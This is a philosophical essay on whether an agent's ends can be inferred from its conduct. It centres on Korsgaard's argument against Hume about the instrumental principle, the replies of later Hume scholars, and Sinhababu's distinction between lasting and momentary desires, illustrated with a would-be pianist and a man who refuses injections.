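# Inferring an agent's ends from its behaviour: Korsgaard's argument against Hume, revealed preference, and the goals of artificial agents

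## Why is it hard to tell what an agent wants from what it does?

People explain each other's actions by saying what the other person wants. For example, a man is hurrying towards the station because he wants to catch a train. People also infer what someone wants from what he does, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all tried to turn that inference into a theory or a method. It usually works, but an ordinary case is enough to show the problem with it.

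Suppose a woman says that she wants to learn the piano. She owns one and is free most evenings, but she has not practised once in the past year. Perhaps she does not want to learn, and only likes the thought of herself as a pianist or was being polite to a musical friend. Perhaps she does want to learn but fails to make herself practise, and goes to bed annoyed with herself every evening. Or perhaps she wants to learn but believes that practice is useless, because a teacher once told her that adults with no ear never improve. In that case, not practising is sensible given what she believes. Someone with a complete record of her hours at the keyboard could not tell which explanation is right, because she would not have practised under any of them.

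What the would-be pianist says counts for something, but it does not settle what she wants either, since saying it is one more thing she does. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knows that the water will poison the inhabitants, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe asks whether a person can determine his own intentions just by saying what they are, and few people would accept that this man can.

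### The two jobs of an end

An end, or goal, is what an agent acts for. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether an agent must actually act for something before it counts as her end, and the piano case depends on the answer.

We use an agent's ends to explain what it does, and also as a standard that it can meet or miss. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account on which a state counts as a desire because of its role, alongside belief, in producing action, whatever it may or may not feel like. According to Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, the most common view among philosophers today is that desires are dispositions, and that they explain actions as dispositions generally explain their manifestations, much as a glass's fragility helps explain why it broke. An end also sets a standard for the agent. If the woman's end is to learn the piano,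 then by spending the year on the sofa she fails by her own standard, whatever anyone else thinks of piano playing.

Anscombe uses a shopping list to distinguish what someone intends from a record of what he does. A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose one of them has butter on it and the basket holds margarine. If the list is the detective's, he has made a mistake in writing it and should correct it, but if it is the shopper's, the mistake is in what he bought, and crossing out "butter" would not fix it.

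An end defined by conduct is like the detective's list. Suppose a theorist uses "her end" to mean whatever the woman's behaviour in fact pursues. Her end this year was then a quiet evening. That description explains some of her behaviour, because it groups many separate evenings together and suggests where she will be tomorrow. But it can never show that she has failed to serve her end, because the definition always assigns her an end that her behaviour serves. If she had practised, her end would have been music, and if she had given up after ten minutes, it would have been ten minutes of music.

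Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) make the same point about preferences in *Practical Reason*. If a theorist ascribes preferences from behaviour alone, as with the "revealed preferences" of economics, then virtually anything an agent chooses can count as an attempt to get the most of what she prefers. The theory then covers all free action. Since, as they put it, an "ought" that nobody could possibly flout is not really an "ought", the theory can no longer serve as a standard.

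*The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* objects to making it true by definition that whoever performs an action desired its end, because a person may search her own motives carefully and find no such desire. This objection relies on introspection, which is not always reliable. But if acting is enough to guarantee that she wanted to act, "she wanted to" may add little to "she did it" as an explanation.

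### Means, beliefs and the instrumental principle

We need a few more terms to say what it would mean for the woman to fail. A means is an action that helps to bring about an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists several ways an action can help. It can cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or be part of it, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. It can also meet a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it, or prevent an obstacle, as a vaccination prevents an illness that might have got in the way. Practice helps cause someone to learn the piano, and it may also be part of learning it.

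A belief is supposed to fit the world. If the woman believes that she practised on Tuesday and learns that she did not, she has to give up the belief. A desire is a state of wanting something, which tends to move the agent towards it in the light of her beliefs. An intention is a more settled state, a commitment to doing something. An agent does not have to give up a desire or an intention when the world fails to match it, so discovering that she has not practised gives the woman no reason to stop intending to. Wallace and Kiesewetter, borrowing from Anscombe, compare an intention to an architect's blueprint and contrast it with a sketch of a finished building.

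The instrumental principle is the requirement to take the means to one's ends. In Way's example from *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no means at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that an agent is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means now, and does not intend that means. A man who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly there does not break the principle if he thinks he can also go by sea. Similarly, a student who intends to earn a doctorate need not intend today to hand in the final paperwork, provided she trusts that she will intend it when the time comes.

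A would-be pianist who goes a year without practising may believe that there is some other way to learn to play well. Or she may believe that practice is indispensable but can wait until next month, and think the same again next month. In either case, she hasn't violated the strict formulation of the requirement to take the means to her ends. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that opportunities for this sort of incoherence may be quite rare. To show that she is incoherent, an observer would have to know what she believed about the need to begin *now*, which can't be inferred from the fact that she didn't practise.

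Practical irrationality, then, is a failure to act as one's own ends and beliefs require, which is different from acting on a false belief. A woman who wants a gin and tonic, and who mixes tonic with petrol because she thinks the bottle contains gin, is making a terrible mistake, but her action fits what she wants and believes. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* describes paradigm cases of irrationality as involving mental states that fail to cohere with one another. So if the pianist sincerely believes that practice is useless, she may be wrong and still be entirely rational. She is practically irrational only if she wants to learn, knows that she must practise now, and doesn't.

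The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways an incoherent agent can become coherent, if the principle requires only that her attitudes fit together. She can intend the means, drop the end, or abandon the belief that the means is necessary. The pianist could sit down and play, but she could also stop wanting to learn, or convince herself that practice makes no difference. Either of those last two changes would make her coherent without any practice, so her evenings would look the same whether she had made one of them or was still incoherent.

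### Hume and the service of the passions

Much of the argument about ends and behaviour starts from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In its best-known sentence, Hume writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he means desires, aversions and emotions in general, including calm ones that a person barely feels.

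Hume argues, roughly, that we want or shun an object because we expect pleasure or pain from it. Reasoning then finds out what causes what, and our desire for an object extends to whatever would bring it about. But knowing that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both, so passion motivates us and reason only directs it. Reason also cannot condemn a passion as false. A belief can misrepresent the world, but a passion, in Hume's view, represents nothing; being angry is no more a copy of something else than being thirsty or over five feet tall is. We can therefore call a passion unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken judgment, either that the thing we fear or hope for exists or that our chosen means will work. Without such a mistake, Hume says, it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his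 finger, or to prefer his own "acknowledg'd lesser good" to his greater.

Millican, in *Hume*, warns that readers commonly take Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions to mean that reason is wholly impotent, while his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, which he preferred to the *Treatise*, gives reason a considerable share in moral judgment. Reason has a substantial role even in the *Treatise*, where Hume holds that once we see that a means will not work, we stop wanting to take it, without any struggle.

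Hume's scheme covers only some versions of the piano case. If the woman is mistaken about the value of practice, the scheme accounts for her error, and Hume expects her to act differently once it is corrected. If she does not want to learn, he finds nothing to criticise. But if she wants to learn, knows how and still stays on the sofa, neither of his two kinds of unreasonable passion covers her, because she has made no mistake. Hume does not deny that this happens, since he remarks that people "often act knowingly against their interest".

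Modern followers of Hume state the position more exactly as two theories, which Sinhababu (2011) sets out in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. According to the Humean theory of action, which is descriptive, agents do whatever maximises the expected satisfaction of their desires. According to the Humean theory of rationality, which is normative, it is rational for them to do so. "Expected" means that the agent weights each outcome by how likely she thinks it is. On this measure, paying one dollar for a one per cent chance of 500 dollars is a good bet because the chance is worth five dollars, even though the bettor does not believe that she will win.

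A little arithmetic shows what happens when an observer uses the theory of action to work backwards from conduct. Let *w* be the strength of the woman's desire to play the piano, *p* the amount by which she thinks an evening's practice would raise her chance of ever playing, and *c* the strength of her desire for an evening on the sofa, which she is sure to get if she stays there. Leaving everything else out, the theory of action has her practise when

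*w* × *p* > *c*

and stay put when the inequality points the other way. She stays put, so the observer concludes that *w* × *p* is no greater than *c*. That is one inequality with three unknowns. With *c* at 1, it holds if *w* is 10 and *p* is 0.02 (she does not much want to play), and equally if *w* is 100 and *p* is 0.001 (she wants to play very much and thinks practice almost useless). It also holds if *w* is 100 and *p* is 0.02, so long as *c* is 5 and the sofa is simply very attractive.

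None of these describes a woman who fails. She would fail only if *w* × *p* were greater than *c* and she still stayed on the sofa, and according to the theory of action this does not happen. An observer who uses that theory to interpret her has therefore ruled out failure before observing her. If the theory of rationality uses the same calculation with the same numbers, whatever she did was also rational. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard turned this coincidence into an objection to Hume.

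### Evidence, truth and failure

Conduct leaves much open about what an agent wants, but there are reasons to start from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) quotes Anscombe's: "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." We can tell that an infant reaching for a spoon wants it, even though the infant cannot say so. Hume gives another reason, that people know their calm desires more by the effects than by any feeling. The woman herself might learn something about what she wants by noticing where she spends her evenings.

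A sign that an agent has a certain end is distinct from the end itself. Three questions are easy to confuse: the evidential question is what supports the claim that the agent has the end, the metaphysical question is what makes that claim true, and the normative question is what makes acting against the end a failure.

Anscombe can seem to move from treating conduct as evidence of intention to treating it as constituting intention. She insists that an enquiry into intention start with what a man actually does, which philosophers who look for intentions purely inside the mind leave until last. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, replies that we may learn about one thing through another without the first depending on the second. Physicists know about electrons through the blips they cause on a measuring device, but electrons are not made of blips. He thinks Anscombe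 can be read more charitably as claiming that nobody can understand what an intention is without first understanding intentional action. That reading seems right, and it makes her claim much weaker than the view that conduct constitutes intention. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, points out that her remark about wanting is also limited. It concerns only wants that lead to action or explain it, not fruitless yearnings, so a woman who longs to play and does nothing about it is not a counterexample.

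Philosophers disagree widely about what wanting is. A person can want something without trying to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet may crave a mango when there are none in the house and she is unwilling to go shopping. The usual response is to define wanting something as being disposed to bring it about, but a person who stutters is disposed to stutter and does not want to. Defenders of the view therefore commonly add a reference to belief: to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. This helps with the stutter, but it also means that no one can infer a desire from behaviour without settling what the agent believes, which is the problem the piano case raised.

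Other theories don't tie desire to action. On one, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has it and displeasure when it seems that one doesn't. Galen Strawson, who defends this theory, argues that there could be creatures that wanted things but had no disposition to act. On other theories, a person desires something when it appears good to them, when their attention keeps returning to it in a favourable light, or when their brain uses it to drive learning by reward. Suppose that the woman glows at the thought of playing and winces when she passes the piano, but has no tendency to sit down at it. She wants to play according to the pleasure theory but not according to the action theory, even though there is no dispute about how she feels or what she is disposed to do.

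Even if we were certain that the woman wants to learn to play, and agreed on what wanting consists in, we would still face the normative question of what is wrong with failing to act on that want. Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that the instrumental principle is itself an objective norm, binding on people whether or not they care to comply, so a philosopher who accepts no objective norms cannot simply assume it. Some philosophers go further and hold that reason does not require coherence between means and ends as such. On their view, the woman has gone wrong only if she had good reason to practise, and merely wanting to play may not have given her one.

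## What is Korsgaard's argument against Hume?

Most philosophers agree that people ought to take the means to their ends, and argue about whether reason requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks where this requirement, the instrumental principle, gets its authority. She rejects two traditional answers. Rationalists treat the principle as a truth that reason grasps, and she thinks they cannot explain how grasping it would move anyone to act. Empiricists, of whom Hume is her main example, have less trouble explaining motivation because they start from what people already want, but she objects that they cannot explain how the principle could guide anyone.

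The central argument against Hume takes up only a few pages. In numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A principle is normative for people, in the sense of setting a standard for what they do, only if they can violate it.
2. A person's end is what she wants most.
3. What she wants most is whatever she actually pursues.
4. So her end is whatever she actually pursues.
5. So nobody can violate the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends.
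6. So the instrumental principle is not normative.

Korsgaard holds the first premise herself and attributes the second and third to Hume. The step from 4 to 5 also assumes that pursuing an end involves taking what one believes to be the means to it. Hume provides this assumption too, since he thinks a desire for something extends to whatever would bring it about. Korsgaard therefore charges Hume, in a passage that Sinhababu quotes, with being "committed to the view that people cannot violate" the principle. This is a stronger charge than saying he thinks people always follow it in practice.

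Hume scholars may dispute whether Hume held the second and third premises, but the objection does not depend on whether he did. As Sinhababu points out, it applies to anyone who gives the same answer to "What will agents do?" and "What is it rational for agents to do?" The modern Humean theories of action and of rationality imply the same answer if they measure desires in the same way.

### Howard and the injections

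Korsgaard gives the example of Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now if he is going to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. Korsgaard stipulates that Howard does not secretly want to die young and would have the treatment if it weren't for this horror. He has not miscalculated either, since he admits that living long and happily matters more than avoiding the injections. Korsgaard describes this, in Hume's own phrase, as choosing his "acknowledg'd lesser good".

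If Howard's end is whatever he pursues, then his end is to avoid injections, and he does not fail at it, although most people would call him irrational. By the same reasoning, the pianist does not fail at her end by spending the evening on the sofa. Hume remarks that people often knowingly act against their interest, but this does not show how they could fail at their ends. If a person's end is whatever she wants most at the time, she still serves it when she acts against her interest.

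But Howard violates the instrumental principle only if a long life is still his end while he is refusing the injections. Korsgaard stipulates that he thinks a long life the greater good, which is not quite the same as having it as his end. Someone who denies that reason requires prudence could say that fear has determined which end Howard prefers, and that his preference is not contrary to reason. The example does not prove that he is failing to pursue an end of his own. We have to add that judgment, though it is a natural one to make about a man who agrees that he would be better off with the treatment.

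A follower of Hume can easily explain mistakes, so it matters that Howard has made none. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, describes a person who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it is vodka. Like the woman who mixes her tonic with petrol, she is wrong about the drink but not irrational, because she does what she believes will get her a martini. If we tell her it is vinegar, she will presumably put it down. We have nothing comparable to tell Howard, because he already knows what the injections would do for him.

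### The premises that carry the weight

Korsgaard's first premise, that people must be able to violate a normative principle, comes from Kant. He held that imperatives apply to a will that does not always do something just because it seems good. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, illustrates this by contrasting laws of nature with traffic laws. If fruit fell faster than a formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation would be false. But a driver who keeps to the left on Route 66 violates American traffic law without making it false.

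Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, uses the king in *The Little Prince* to illustrate what happens when violation is impossible. The king tolerates no disobedience, and he avoids it by commanding only what would happen anyway. When the little prince can't help yawning, the king orders him to yawn. The order leaves the prince too frightened to yawn, so the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. The king also agrees to command a sunset, but he checks an almanac first and promises it for about twenty to eight that evening.

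Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that such commands are empty, but he doubts that the possibility of violation is quite the right test. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. Suppose that a volunteer refuses because she thinks it wrong to harm innocent people. That norm guided her, even though she could not have violated it, since the shocks would not have hurt anyone. Hubin thinks the king's commands are empty because the king adjusts them to fit his subjects' conduct, rather than the other way round.

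This correction is fair, but Korsgaard's argument still holds. A theorist who defines Howard's end as whatever he pursues is adjusting the end to fit Howard's conduct, just as the king adjusts his commands.

Fix takes from the philosopher Douglas Lavin three answers to the harder question of what sort of violation must be possible. The weakest is that some possible agent could violate the principle. A stronger answer is that the person to whom the principle applies could violate it, for whatever reason. The strongest is that she could violate it through a practical error that does not derive from a defect in her beliefs or theoretical reasoning. Korsgaard needs the strongest answer. If any kind of violation were enough, Hume could point to the vinegar drinker, who fails to take a means that actually works. But Lavin argues that the strongest answer rules out a perfectly rational agent who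 never acts incorrectly and is still subject to principles. Anyone who thinks such an agent is possible has a reason to reject the version of the premise that Korsgaard needs.

The argument depends on its second premise, that a person's end is what she wants *most*. If everything Howard wanted counted as an end, he would be failing one of his ends by refusing the injections, and the argument would fail at the outset. Anyone who gave up one thing for another would also be failing an end, and the instrumental principle gives no way to choose between two ends that cannot be achieved together. Identifying a person's end with her strongest desire solves this problem, and it also means that Howard has not failed to pursue any end.

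The third premise is the most vulnerable. Korsgaard writes that Hume's criterion of what a person wants most "appears to be what he actually does". As with Anscombe's account of intention, this could mean that conduct is evidence of what he wants most or that it constitutes what he wants most. Hubin finds the same ambiguity in the economists' slogan that choice reveals preference. Korsgaard's argument works only if, for Hume, conduct constitutes what a person wants most. If conduct is merely evidence, Howard may want to live more than he wants to avoid injections and still fail to act accordingly, even if an observer would find it hard to tell.

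Hubin doubts that Hume held the stronger view. He points to Hume's remark that we sometimes choose means that are insufficient for our end, which would be impossible if our conduct always revealed our ends. Korsgaard could reply that conduct reveals ends once we take beliefs into account. The vinegar drinker's behaviour shows that she wants vodka, provided we know what she thinks is in the glass. So Hume's remark shows that a person can fail to achieve her end, but not that she can fail to pursue it, which is the failure Korsgaard says Hume cannot allow.

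### Two ways to separate ends from conduct

Korsgaard says the problem would be solved if a follower of Hume could distinguish a person's ends from what the person actually pursues. She considers two ways of drawing this distinction and argues that each requires more than the instrumental principle.

One way is to say that a person's ends are what she has *reason* to want. Howard has reason to want a long life, so a long life is his end, and he fails to take the means to it when he refuses the injections. This explains why he is irrational, but it needs a further principle about what people have reason to want, because the instrumental principle only requires people to take the means to whatever ends they have. A follower of Hume would also have to give up the claim that reason can criticise a desire only when the desire rests on a mistake.

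The other way is psychological. Korsgaard distinguishes what a person thinks she wants, or wants "locally", from what she "really wants". Perhaps Howard wants only for the moment to get away from the needle, and really wants to live. An advantage of this approach is that it relies on a fact about Howard instead of a judgment about what is worth wanting. But Korsgaard asks why he should do what he really wants rather than what he is in fact going to do. His real desire can set a standard that his action fails to meet only if there is something like a requirement of reason to do what one really wants, even when tempted not to. She concludes that this solution also goes beyond instrumental rationality.

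Her argument about real desires is harder to assess. Hubin finds it puzzling at first, because "a person ought to pursue what he really wants" seems to be just what an instrumentalist of Hume's kind already believes. He then suggests that Korsgaard may be separating two claims. The first, which nearly everyone accepts, is that if a person has reason to bring about an end, she has reason to take the means. The second is that wanting something gives her reason to bring it about. A follower of Hume needs both claims, but only the first is about means. It implies that if Howard has reason to live to sixty, he has reason to have the injections, but not that wanting to live to sixty gives him a reason to live that long.

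If that is the complaint, it does not depend on whether people can violate the principle, as Hubin also notes. Someone who thought that people always pursue their ends would still have to explain why having an end gives them a reason to pursue it. Korsgaard therefore seems to object both that Hume makes failure impossible and that he does not explain why a desire should have any authority over the person who has it. A follower of Hume could answer the first objection, perhaps by measuring desires differently in the two theories, as Sinhababu does, but would still have to answer the second.

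Korsgaard concludes from this, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, that the instrumental principle cannot stand on its own. She argues that reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it also requires them to have some ends. She thinks it is incoherent to hold, as many philosophers do, that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason. If Howard has no reason to go on living, learning that he needs the injections to live gives him no reason to have them. She holds that all these requirements rest on the agent's autonomy.

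The conclusion is stronger than her discussion of real desires supports. "Do what you really want" is a principle about ends, so someone who accepts it has gone beyond the instrumental principle. But it directs people to different ends, depending on what they want. A follower of Hume could accept it and still reject any requirement of morality, or even of prudence. Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that some ends are required of everyone.

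One could also accept Korsgaard's claim that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are required, but deny that any are. It would follow that we are not required to take the means. *Against All Reason?* (Finlay, 2023) defends scepticism about the instrumental norm, and describes Hume as holding that the only genuine form of practical reason is theoretical reason in the service of desire, as when we calculate the means to an end. On that description, Hume need not have been trying to explain why any principle of practical reason has authority. He could then accept Korsgaard's conclusion that he has no such principle, but he would have to stop calling Howard irrational.

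### Real desires and "ought" in *The Myth of Egoism*

Korsgaard returned to the appeal to what people really want in *The Myth of Egoism*, a lecture she gave at the University of Kansas in October 1999. She criticises a combination of two views that she thinks is common among philosophers and social scientists. The first is that a rational person maximises the satisfaction of her own desires, which Korsgaard calls the egoistic principle. The second is that practical reason requires only taking the means to one's ends. She calls someone who holds both views an instrumental egoist.

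The instrumental principle and the egoistic principle seem inconsistent, because the first leaves open what a person's ends should be, while the second requires her to pursue maximum satisfaction and prefer it to any particular thing she wants. The instrumental egoist replies that maximum satisfaction is only the fullest possible realisation of the ends she already has, not an extra end. Korsgaard compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that, since each person desires her own happiness, the sum of everyone's happiness is desirable. Increasing the sum may mean sacrificing the happiness of someone who may never have wanted the sum. Similarly, maximising the satisfaction of someone's desires may mean frustrating one of them, however strong.

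According to Korsgaard, instrumental egoists overlook this conflict because they assume that what people really want, deep down, is always consistent with their happiness. If someone is about to drink vinegar that she has mistaken for vodka, we can say "You don't really want to drink that", and we are right. The instrumental egoist has to say that, in the same sense, an addict does not really want heroin and a man in a rage does not really want to break the window. But an addict can know what he is taking and want it very much. Korsgaard finds the assumption "not only false but hilarious" as a claim about human psychology. She quotes Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, who observed that people "daily, hourly sacrifice the greatest known interest" to such things as fancy, love and hatred.

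Korsgaard thinks we are tempted to say that the addict doesn't really want heroin because we believe the desire is irrational and that he would lose it if he thought rationally. Even if both beliefs are true, it does not follow that he lacks the desire before he has done any thinking. According to Korsgaard, the instrumental egoist falsely assumes that practical reasoning only uncovers what we already want. If that were so, deliberating about whether to take heroin would be an enquiry into one's own psychology. In her view, we deliberate to work out what we *ought* to want. To say what the addict "really" wants is therefore to assume a view about which ends are rational, and the instrumental principle cannot justify such a view.

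Korsgaard calls this assumption an unconscious one that shows up in the way people argue. Her objection is convincing against anyone who explains away the addict's desire as confusion, but a follower of Hume who admits that the addict is thinking clearly and still wants the heroin does not make that mistake.

A second false assumption, she argues, is that rational principles merely describe how certain judgments affect the will. Suppose that people wanted only what was consistent with their happiness. Then anyone who saw that something would make her unhappy would stop wanting it, and anyone who pursued such a thing would have miscalculated. Nobody would ever knowingly violate the egoistic principle. Korsgaard thinks that people who see no need to justify the instrumental principle make the same assumption about it. When someone does not take the means to an end, they conclude that she does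 not really want the end or is mistaken about how to achieve it, so they never have to consider that she might be irrational.

This changes what "ought" means. On this view, if I tell you that you ought to see a dentist about a tooth, I am only predicting that you would be motivated to go if you understood that your happiness depended on it, not recommending that you go. Korsgaard compares this with saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he isn't, something has gone wrong, perhaps with the traffic, but being late doesn't make him irrational. Likewise, if you understand that your happiness depends on seeing the dentist and still don't want to go, I can say only that my prediction was wrong. I am like the detective in Anscombe's shopping-list example, who has to correct his list when it doesn't match what the shopper buys.

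Korsgaard adds that we can predict many things about people that have nothing to do with reason. If we could reliably predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, we would not conclude that reason requires them to. This is a good argument that a principle is not rational merely because it describes how people behave, but it does not show that a principle everyone inevitably follows could not be rational. To show that, she still needs the premise that people must be able to violate a normative principle.

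An instrumental egoist might point out that addicts often tell themselves that the drug will do no harm just this once, as they would if addiction clouded their judgment. Korsgaard agrees that something like this happens, but she thinks the addiction first makes the addict act against his better judgment, and he then adopts the belief to hide his loss of control from himself. She compares him to someone who does something odd because of a post-hypnotic suggestion and, when asked why, makes up a plausible story and believes it. She offers no experiments to show that addicts usually do this. But if some do, an addict's account of what he believed is poor evidence of whether he was mistaken or irrational, since he would take the drug and give the same excuse in either case.

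## Can a follower of Hume answer the argument?

Some replies to Korsgaard are about Hume himself, who may never have accepted the instrumental principle. Others are about people in general, who may be able to fail to pursue their own ends even if Hume is right about what moves them. A more radical reply is to agree that the principle lacks the authority she looks for but deny that this is a problem.

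### Did Hume accept the principle?

In discussions of practical reasoning, "Humean" usually means instrumentalist, someone who thinks that the only practical reasoning is working out how to get what we already want. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume was not an instrumentalist. Millgram examines Hume's argument for the claim that reason is the slave of the passions. Hume argues that all reasoning is either mathematical or about matters of fact, and that neither kind leads to a choice or an action by itself. It follows that no reasoning is practical, not even reasoning from ends to means.

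Suppose a man wants a persimmon, realises there is one on top of the refrigerator and has no competing desires, yet feels no wish to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call him irrational, but on Millgram's reading, Hume could say only that he is unusual. Most people who want an end also come to want the means, and evolution may explain why, but someone who doesn't has made no mistake.

Defenders of the instrumentalist reading sometimes note that Hume says only that reason *alone* never produces action, which seems to allow reasoning that starts from a desire. Millgram replies that an instrumentalist treats desires as premises. Nearly all reasoning needs premises, so if that were Hume's point, he would have shown nothing special about practical reasoning. This reply seems right about the word "alone", but Millgram also admits that Hume's argument begs the question, since anyone who believes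 in practical reasoning will say that it is a third kind of reasoning, neither mathematical nor factual.

The philosopher Jean Hampton also denied that Hume accepted the instrumental principle, and she thought that his view of reason defied common sense. The economist Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, is more sympathetic. He reads Hume as a psychologist of decision and finds nothing missing from his account. On this reading, desires are feelings that push people towards things. Feelings are not statements, so they cannot contradict each other as statements can, and the rules of consistency for statements do not apply to them.

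Sugden (2020), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, considers what this means for people who give in to temptation. Someone might say that £102 tomorrow would be as good as £100 today. If he is asked what sum in 366 days would be as good as £100 in 365 days, he will probably name a figure much closer to £100. He may therefore plan to wait the extra day for £101, but take the £100 when the year is up. Hume noticed this pattern and blamed it on a "natural infirmity". Sugden thinks that Hume's own theory of mind does not justify this phrase, because the man wanted one thing and then another, which is "a change of will, not a failure of will".

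If Sugden is right, Howard, who refuses life-saving injections out of horror, has simply stopped wanting them enough. This position is consistent, but it requires correcting Hume, who writes of regretting his weakness and looking for ways to restrain himself. It is therefore better as an account of what Hume should have said than as proof that Korsgaard misread him.

Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, rejects both the instrumentalist and the sceptical reading of Hume. On Dorsey's reading, Hume means by "reason" a faculty that discovers facts, and even if this faculty cannot condemn a passion, something else might. For all Hume has said, preferring Pabst Blue Ribbon to Guinness might be an error of passion, though not of reason. Dorsey accuses Millgram of inferring that there are no reasons for action from the claim that the faculty of reason is never practical. Sugden notes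 that Hume counts perseverance and resolution among the virtues, as traits that observers esteem, so Hume could say that Howard lacks a virtue without calling him irrational.

If Hume did not hold the instrumental principle, the fact that people cannot violate it is no objection to him. But this does not help his modern followers, many of whom do hold it, and Smith (1988) argues in *Reason and Desire* that they should. Suppose that a collector wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy that painting. His beliefs may all be in order, so no rule about belief explains what is wrong with him. Smith compares him to someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but does not believe that *q*. We criticise that person even when *q* is false, because we expect people to form new beliefs from old ones in certain ways, and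 we expect something similar of desires.

Smith adds that although he wants money and believes he could get some by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, it is not irrational of him to have no desire to do so, given everything else he wants. With this qualification, he thinks a follower of Hume can accept a rule connecting ends and means and still deny that morality is a requirement of reason. He calls Hume's position too austere and Kant's too extravagant. Anyone who takes this middle position still has to explain how people can break the rule.

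### Lasting desires and momentary force

Sinhababu explains it by measuring desires in two ways. A dispositional desire is a lasting one, whose strength stays the same while its motivational force varies with circumstances. He argues that "desire" should refer to the motivational force at the moment of decision in the Humean theory of action, and to the lasting strength in the Humean theory of rationality. People then do whatever they are most strongly moved to do, and it is rational for them to do whatever best satisfies their lasting desires, given their beliefs. These are usually the same action, because a desire's motivational force depends heavily on its lasting strength. When they differ, the person acts irrationally.

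The difference often comes from vividness, an idea Sinhababu takes from Hume. We imagine things more vividly when they are close to us in space or time, and our passions for them become more violent. The sight of a chocolate dessert on the tray can overcome a desire to diet, and the comforts of a warm bed are more vivid to someone lying in it than the benefits of a day's work. Howard can picture the needle much more easily than himself at sixty. None of these images is a belief, so the person need not be wrong about anything.

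We already talk about lasting desires in everyday life. Aisling, a shopkeeper, may want Ireland to be free more than she wants any amount of money, even while she is serving a customer or asleep. Sinhababu's most useful example is a man trying to give up smoking. Even while he sleeps, we can say that he wants to quit more than he wants to smoke, although he would light a cigarette in a smoky room. He states this preference when asked, and he avoids smoky places because he knows he would smoke there.

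In a smoky room, the smoker is more disposed to smoke than to abstain, so his stronger lasting desire cannot simply be a disposition to choose one thing over the other in every situation. Sinhababu admits that philosophers have trouble saying exactly what such a state is, but he believes in it mainly because it explains a great deal. Learning how to meet some old friends would move him more than learning where to get chewing gum, and learning where to get Styrofoam would not move him at all. These differences persist as particular beliefs and images come and go, and he attributes them to the lasting strengths of his desires.

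Vividness alone does not make an action irrational. Someone who shudders at the needle and has the injection anyway acts rationally, because she acts on her stronger lasting desire. Irrationality can also have other sources. Depression may stop a person from acting on her strongest lasting desire, and an impulse may move her before a stronger desire has had time to take effect.

### Howard's choice in numbers

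Sinhababu's theory is easier to test with numbers, though he gives none himself. Suppose Howard's lasting desire for a long life has a strength of 10 and his lasting aversion to injections has a strength of 4. Suppose also that he is certain the injections will work and that he will die early without them. On this theory, it is rational for him to have the injections because 10 is more than 4.

At the clinic, a nurse unwraps the needle, and the force of his aversion triples to 12. He pictures old age no more vividly than before, so his desire for a long life still has a force of 10. He refuses the treatment because 12 is more than 10. He has done what he was most strongly moved to do, as the theory of action predicts, and has acted against his stronger lasting desire without making any mistake about the treatment. He would have gone through with it if the needle had only doubled his aversion,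 to 8, or if he had pictured his later life just as vividly as the needle, so that his desire for a long life also tripled, to 30.

Another man might want a long life just as much, but have a lasting aversion to injections of 12, which vividness does not increase. He would also refuse. According to Sinhababu's theory, his refusal would be rational, because he would lose more by having the injections than he would gain. Someone watching the two men at the clinic would see no difference between them. The refusal shows only that the lasting aversion, multiplied by however much the needle intensifies it, is more than 10. An aversion of 4 that triples, one of 6 that doubles and one of 12 that stays the same would all lead to refusal.

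To tell the men apart, we would have to see what they choose when the needle is far away. If a doctor offers each of them an appointment in three months, Howard should accept, since his aversion is still only 4, and the other man should decline. Howard would give us better evidence if he also made it hard for himself to back out, perhaps by paying a large deposit or by asking his brother to drive him there and ignore his protests. This is precommitment, and the smoker does something similar when he avoids smoky bars. A man whose aversion is always 12 has no reason to precommit, because he would rather avoid the injection even now.

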